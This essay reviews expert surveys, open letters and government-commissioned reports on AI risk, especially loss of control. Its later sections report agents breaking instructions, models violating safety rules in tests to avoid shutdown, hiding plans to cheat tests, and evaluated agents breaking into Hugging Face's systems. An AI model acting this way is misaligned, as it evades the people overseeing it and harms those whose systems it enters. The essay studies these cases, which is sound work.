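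Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had tried to find out whether non-respondents held different views for their earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, published in 2016. They picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered, too few to settle much, but their forecasts gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI to arrive later. One invited expert had refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire", and refusals like his would make the field look more worried than it is. But even in the table's last row, almost a quarter of the field would see at least a 10% chance of extinction.

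Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience was not made up of AI researchers, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but most of the gap surely comes from who chose to attend.

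### What has changed since 2023

Apparently nobody has repeated the extinction questions on the same scale since 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the first of them to 241 AI models from 33 developers, but could compare their answers only with those of the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023. The models' answers can't replace a new survey, because the models learned from human writing that may well include the old one. Researchers may be far more worried than they were three years ago, as the letters of 2026 suggest, but the letters can't measure the change.

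Newer surveys have asked about other things:

- The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, questions a fixed panel of computer scientists, economists and others every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the aim is to record their beliefs in numbers and follow them over time. The panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.
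- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had met few of the core ideas of AI safety. This may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't show who is right.
- In 2026 CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, surveyed 350 experts, who listed job disruption, democratic backsliding and "regulatory capture", meaning AI companies gaining power over the governments that should oversee them, among their top concerns.
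- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then the centralisation of power with 23.5%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so the experts agreed only slightly more than chance on what to fear first.

The Forecasting Research Institute's report on its expert panel at first gave a 23% chance that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. Critics objected to this wording in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), because the question had asked members what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match. The predicted share equals the probability only if it will be obvious in 2030 which scenario has come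 true. Someone who was certain that AI would land between two scenarios, and that the panel would split, could also answer 23%. The Institute corrected the wording of the report.

### The main objections

Critics of the letters point out that signatories choose themselves, and more signatures don't fix this. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies with many thousands of staff, and nobody knows how many of the others read the text and rejected it. But a letter can be useful without representing a field. Before 2023 a politician could have supposed that no serious computer scientist feared human extinction from AI, and Hinton's and Bengio's signatures were enough to refute that.

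A more damaging objection concerns the company leaders who signed. The Center for AI Safety lists Hassabis and Amodei, who ran two of the largest laboratories, under "AI Scientists" rather than "Other Notable Figures". LeCun called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn about AGI while building it. After the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.

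The suspicion is reasonable, especially about rules that large companies could afford and small ones couldn't. It applies less well to people who gave something up, like Coxon, or who ask for limits that would hurt their own employers. LeCun worked for a competitor when he made his charge, so the same suspicion applies to him. The safest course is to give no weight to what chief executives say about the size of the risk, whether they call it large or small. That still leaves Hinton, Bengio, Russell and most of the 2,778 survey respondents, as well as many researchers who put the risk near zero.

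AI researchers are not trained forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics within about 27 years, and AI did so in under three. Experts on the newer panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

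These errors all run in the same direction, with experts expecting slower progress than occurred. Averaging many forecasts helps when the errors are random, which these weren't. But a researcher who underestimates the speed of progress may still overestimate the chance that AI kills everyone, and nobody can check that second forecast. The surveys are therefore better evidence that specialists find the danger credible than that its probability is 5%, 10% or any other number.

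The last common objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. When the 2023 statement came out, the linguist Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of pointing at an imaginary monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, replied that society had to deal with both kinds of danger.

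The survey supports Hendrycks as far as researchers are concerned. Respondents most often rated the spread of false information as worthy of substantial or extreme concern, at 86%, and many of the same people saw a real chance of extinction. Bender's charge was about companies and headlines, though, so a survey of researchers can't settle it. Legislators have limited time, and a statement containing the word "extinction" will get more front-page coverage than one on bias in hiring.

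### Compared with a society's statement

Open letters are faster than surveys or society studies. The four executives needed nine hours, and the mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse within days of the Fields medallists' declaration. Grace and colleagues released their survey results about three months after sending invitations, which is still quicker than most National Academies studies. But a society that has already done the work, as ACM's committees sometimes have, can publish nearly as quickly as a letter's organisers.

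A good survey represents researchers' views better than any other available source, even if 85% of those invited don't respond. A society's statement is the next best source if members can comment or vote on it, but a much weaker one if only a few officers approved it. A society's name on a survey doesn't by itself improve the sample, as the small 2025 AAAI survey of 475 volunteers shows.

Professional societies should be able to be more precise than open letters or surveys, because they can define their terms, give reasons and separate evidence from judgment, as the IPCC does with its scale of probabilities. Organisers of open letters have to choose between a general statement that hundreds of people will sign and a specific demand that many of them would refuse. The March 2023 pause letter called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it divided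 the field. The May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which was 22 words long, won support from much of the field but did not commit its signatories to any action. Surveys produce exact numbers, but their estimates of extinction risk depend on how the question is worded.

A society also remains responsible for its statement after publishing it. Its members can protest and force a revision, as the petroleum geologists did over climate change, and the American Geophysical Union reviews its positions every few years. The people behind an open letter have no such duty. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's website was still inviting visitors to sign a demand that companies immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, although the industry had already built far more powerful models.

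## Scientific reports commissioned by governments

Since 2023, governments have set up two bodies to review the evidence on AI, much as they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both bodies publish scientific assessments, which can explain their reasoning at greater length than an open letter. Both have also addressed the risk of losing control of AI, which most professional and scientific societies have avoided.

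### The report that came out of Bletchley

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit wanted a shared account of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The first edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists checked the early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel. According to Bengio's summary of the report, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate".

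Governments chose some of the people who commented on the draft, but no government approved the text. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models the report assesses, also reviewed the draft. That looks questionable by the standard of the National Academies' conflict-of-interest rules, though the writers were free to ignore the companies' comments.

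According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, of anyone in the writing or advisory groups, or even of Bengio. More than 100 experts therefore contributed without committing themselves to its claims. This presumably made it easier for people with views as different as those of Geoffrey Hinton, who fears human extinction, and Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will do much for productivity, to advise on the same text. It also means that a minister can't cite the report as the opinion of any of them.

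### What the 2026 edition says about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

Besides capability, a system would need a tendency to act against its developers' intentions, and the report explains two ways it could acquire one. First, developers may reward a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored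 it and went to the old spot.

The third condition is an environment that lets the system do damage. That depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might copy itself onto other machines, whereas a customer service chatbot could not. This is the condition that governments and companies can control most directly, but restricting AI in critical systems gives up some of its benefits.

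Bengio and colleagues write that researchers lack detailed accounts of how a loss of control would unfold, and that there are no agreed thresholds at which safeguards should become compulsory. They add that even with thresholds, capabilities might combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a model had crossed one.

The report describes the rival positions in a disagreement and looks for the assumption that separates them. For example, some economists expect new work to make up for what AI takes over, while others expect much lower wages and employment. The report traces much of this disagreement to whether they think AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. This is more useful than counting the economists on each side, because readers learn what evidence might settle the question. For AI progress up to 2030, the report gives four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation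 to acceleration.

### What changed from 2025

The first edition covered environmental damage, copyright infringement and loss of privacy, among other subjects (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). The second edition dropped these three subjects, along with bias, and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

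Bengio thought when both editions appeared that existing systems could not escape human control, but his reasons had weakened by the second. In early 2025 he told the Guardian that an AI unable to plan far ahead would hardly be able to escape, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. A year later, agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often, and some learned to hide their plans for cheating on tests. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio named agents that run for long periods, hold passwords and interact with one another as a key new risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

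### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The United States and China each have two nationals on the panel. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

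The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before a UN conference on governing AI in Geneva. In the disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" among its members, presumably meaning "not unanimous". No member had to endorse every point. The description of the panel's work lists a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but no outside review. Wider consultation was planned for later.

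The report covers many more topics than Bengio's other one, including schools, farming, children's rights and the many languages that AI handles badly. It found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China 15%, which leaves most countries dependent on systems they can't inspect. It also presented conflicting evidence on AI's effect on work. Young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel took the difference as a sign that institutions affect the outcome, though the two studies also measured different groups.

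The panel wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Abdulla (2026) made this warning the headline of *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*. The accompanying evidence matters more than the warning, which is weak by itself because science can't guarantee the good behaviour of most complicated things. Agents had already broken instructions, and in laboratory tests some had violated safety rules to avoid being shut down. The panel also warned that AI may lead to "catastrophic outcomes" if risk management keeps falling behind capabilities.

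The panel was less forthcoming about what it didn't know. It gave seven examples of subjects on which it couldn't draw confident conclusions, including jobs, energy use and biological weapons, but not loss of control. The panel seems fairly sure that nobody has reliable methods of control, but how likely a disaster is remains a separate question, and the list would have been the natural place to acknowledge that.

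The two reports also aren't independent, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reports would be. Besides Bengio, the panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers on the Safety Report. The panel cites that report for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", that governments may have to act before the evidence is good or else find that it is too late.

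### How governments and critics received it

At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said "the science is here" and told governments not to wait, according to UN News (2026). The panel may not prescribe policy, so the advice was his own. Chinese responses were favorable. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported the findings without objection, and a commentary from Fudan University praised experts from different countries for agreeing on so much so quickly.

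The Geneva conference was open to all 193 member states, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China, the two main AI powers, as moving further apart that summer. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that in late September President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which set him apart even from Xi Jinping. Days later his administration signed its voluntary accord with AI companies, so it was not completely opposed to action.

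The summer's toughest government measure came before the report. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, three days after their release, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. Abdulla reports that the department acted on a claim, disputed by Anthropic, that users could bypass one model's safeguards to find software flaws. The department lifted the order on 30 June. A government worried about a particular model will apparently act on a specific finding without waiting for an international assessment.

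Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel had been too cautious about blame. He compared definitions of AI since 2019 and found that they had gradually obscured the role of designers. The panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which he thought undermined its own statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. His criticism of the definition has merit, though the panel says elsewhere that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The 40 scientists may have watered down the text themselves by looking for wording they could all accept, whereas people usually worry that governments will do this.

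### A faster format

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also issue short briefs between its annual reports, and it published the first on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Safety Report had set out the same three conditions in February.

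The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is close to Yann LeCun's view that such incidents are mainly engineering failures. Its graver lesson was that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better isolation would solve the problem if poor cybersecurity were the only cause, but if the panel is right about training, agents will keep looking for ways around the isolation as they become more capable. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

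This is hard to compare with the February report, which found that current systems did not pose an immediate risk, because the two bodies define loss of control differently. The UN panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear way to recover. Somebody did stop the agents, so the incident falls short of the Safety Report's definition and arguably meets part of the panel's. The same scientist heads both bodies, so they could at least agree on a definition.

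### Beside the climate panel

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | A bureau elected by governments picks authors from nominees | Governments nominate advisers, not writers | General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Who settles the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The members, by broad consensus |
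| Defined terms for probability | Yes | None in its introduction | None |
| How often | Every few years | About once a year | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The AI reports' lack of a defined scale of terms is a weakness. Because the climate panel defines its terms, readers can trace how its confidence grew from one report to the next. Readers who compare the AI reports over the next ten years will find phrases such as "growing evidence" and will have to guess whether the writers had become more worried or had only changed their style. The AI bodies could at least adopt the climate panel's separate confidence scale, which does not require probabilities.

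Scientific reports go out of date faster on AI than on climate. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long by the time a yearly report was replaced. The panel's July report gave 45% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects, and in November Anthropic reported 74% for a new model that could use tools. The Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, so its finding about current systems was about seven months old when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

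Statements that models can't do something go out of date first. The panel's warning that reliable control methods are lacking has held up better, because it depends on slower research. An annual report is probably good enough for findings like that warning, but statements about what models can't do need the briefs. Faster publication leaves less time for checking, and the panel released its September brief in an advance, unedited version.

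### What societies do in them

Societies have a small role in the Safety Report and no formal role in the UN panel. The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences were among about 30 civil society reviewers of the 2026 edition, though reviewing a draft doesn't commit an academy to its conclusions. Clara Neppel of IEEE was a senior adviser. AAAI and ACM weren't reviewers, but Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the safety chapter in AAAI's 2025 report, were also senior advisers. The UN panel mentions IEEE only as one of many places where companies, governments and scientists can talk.

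An academy may help more by improving the Safety Report than by issuing another statement. No computing society could easily gather the 100 experts, nominees from 29 countries and comments from every leading AI company that contributed to the report. A committee that wrote its own review would probably mostly repeat the report, later and with fewer people.

The argument works for reviewing the literature, but that is all both bodies do. Neither may recommend policies, so neither can answer the question 42 fellows put to the Royal Society about whether to call the pace of AI an emergency. Both also depend heavily on Bengio, who has signed the 2023 statement on extinction and the call to prohibit superintelligence. A minister who disagrees with those letters has an easy excuse to distrust the assessments too. That would be unfair to the other contributors, and the excuse would be harder to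 use if a society checked the findings through its own procedure.

Governments can also withdraw their support. The US Department of Commerce was named on the 2025 Safety Report, but the United States is not among the countries listed in 2026. Bengio said that the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons aren't clear, and it was also leaving other international bodies at the time.

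Giving governments a say in a report's wording makes them less likely to leave but more likely to soften the text. The climate panel accepts some softening in return for a summary that governments find hard to disown. The AI bodies give governments no power over the wording, so their texts can be blunter, but a government that dislikes one can ignore it. Governments still have some influence through funding. The UN panel's secretariat credits Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund with making its work possible, and a British government institute helps to run the Safety Report's secretariat.

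Academies could publicly judge the AI reports, as they did the climate panel's work in 2001, and say which findings on loss of control they accept and which they think go too far. The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for a conference in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.
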